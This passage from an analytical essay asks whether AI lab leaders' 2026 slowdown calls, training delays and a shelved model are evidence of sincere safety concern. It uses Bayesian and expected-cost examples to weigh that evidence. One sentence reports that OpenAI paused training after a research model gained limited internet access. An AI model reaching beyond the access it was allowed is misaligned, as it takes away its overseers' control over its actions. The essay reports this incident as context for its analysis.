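A company with Anthropic's non-cancellable bills might not survive losing that much business while its rivals kept selling. That risk gives a sincere leader good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but much less reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks.

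### The September calls

Leaders of the largest labs asked for a slower pace in 2026. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every lab, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh also count Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

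These statements are some evidence of concern, since not everyone in the industry made them. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes other tech leaders who bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. But making the statements required little sacrifice. The evaluators were the only one of the three steps that Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else.

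The leaders also had other motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown could protect the company's lead. Its rivals could have supported one because it might give them time to catch up. Since self-interest could explain every company's support for a joint slowdown, that support is weak evidence of what any leader believes.

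Suppose a sincere leader would endorse a joint slowdown 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 75 percent. If a leader endorses one, an observer whose confidence in that leader's sincerity had fallen to 45 percent because of the low budget should raise it to 50 percent.

The first agreement that followed was September's White House Accord. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and lets each lab develop as fast as it likes. In his model, it doesn't slow the race.

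Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as committing the company to the evaluators but making the rest of the slowdown depend on the whole industry. Amodei has also called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This position fits a fear of rivals better than a talent shortage, because scarce researchers could use extra months at Anthropic to make its own models safer even if no other lab slowed down. Gan's model gives the position some support, though, because when one lab holds back, the others slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a common rule.

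### Delays that cost something

Anthropic later slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

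The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a heavy loss.

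If the probability of catastrophe at the start of Gan's scenario were 25 percent, and every lab then paused capability research for six weeks, the probability would fall to about 22.6 percent. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $24 billion. Anthropic's delay is worth less because it affects only one training run at one lab, but the estimate shows why someone who believed those odds would want more delay.

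In his reply to Calvin, Amodei cited a longer record of expensive choices, including support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, strict filters against biological misuse, and a delay to Anthropic's Mythos model. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in compute deals and a change to Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its promise to slow or stop alone if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The dropped promise matters most here because slowing or stopping is the one remedy that a shortage of researchers can't prevent.

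OpenAI also paused training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Axios had reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning in August. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might also pause after losing control of a model, so these pauses barely help to identify a sincere leader.

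The shelved model is better evidence of sincerity. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, but the sacrifice was fairly short because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Suppose a sincere leader would accept a costly delay 40 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent of the time. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that a lab's leader is sincere should become 67 percent confident after seeing the lab accept such a delay, or 43 percent confident after seeing it turn one down. A delay should raise the observer's confidence less if the lab had commercial reasons to wait.

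Anthropic now plans to start pretraining in January 2027, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if necessary. If the security or alignment work is unfinished by then, another delay would be hard to explain as publicity, especially if a rival had just released a stronger model.
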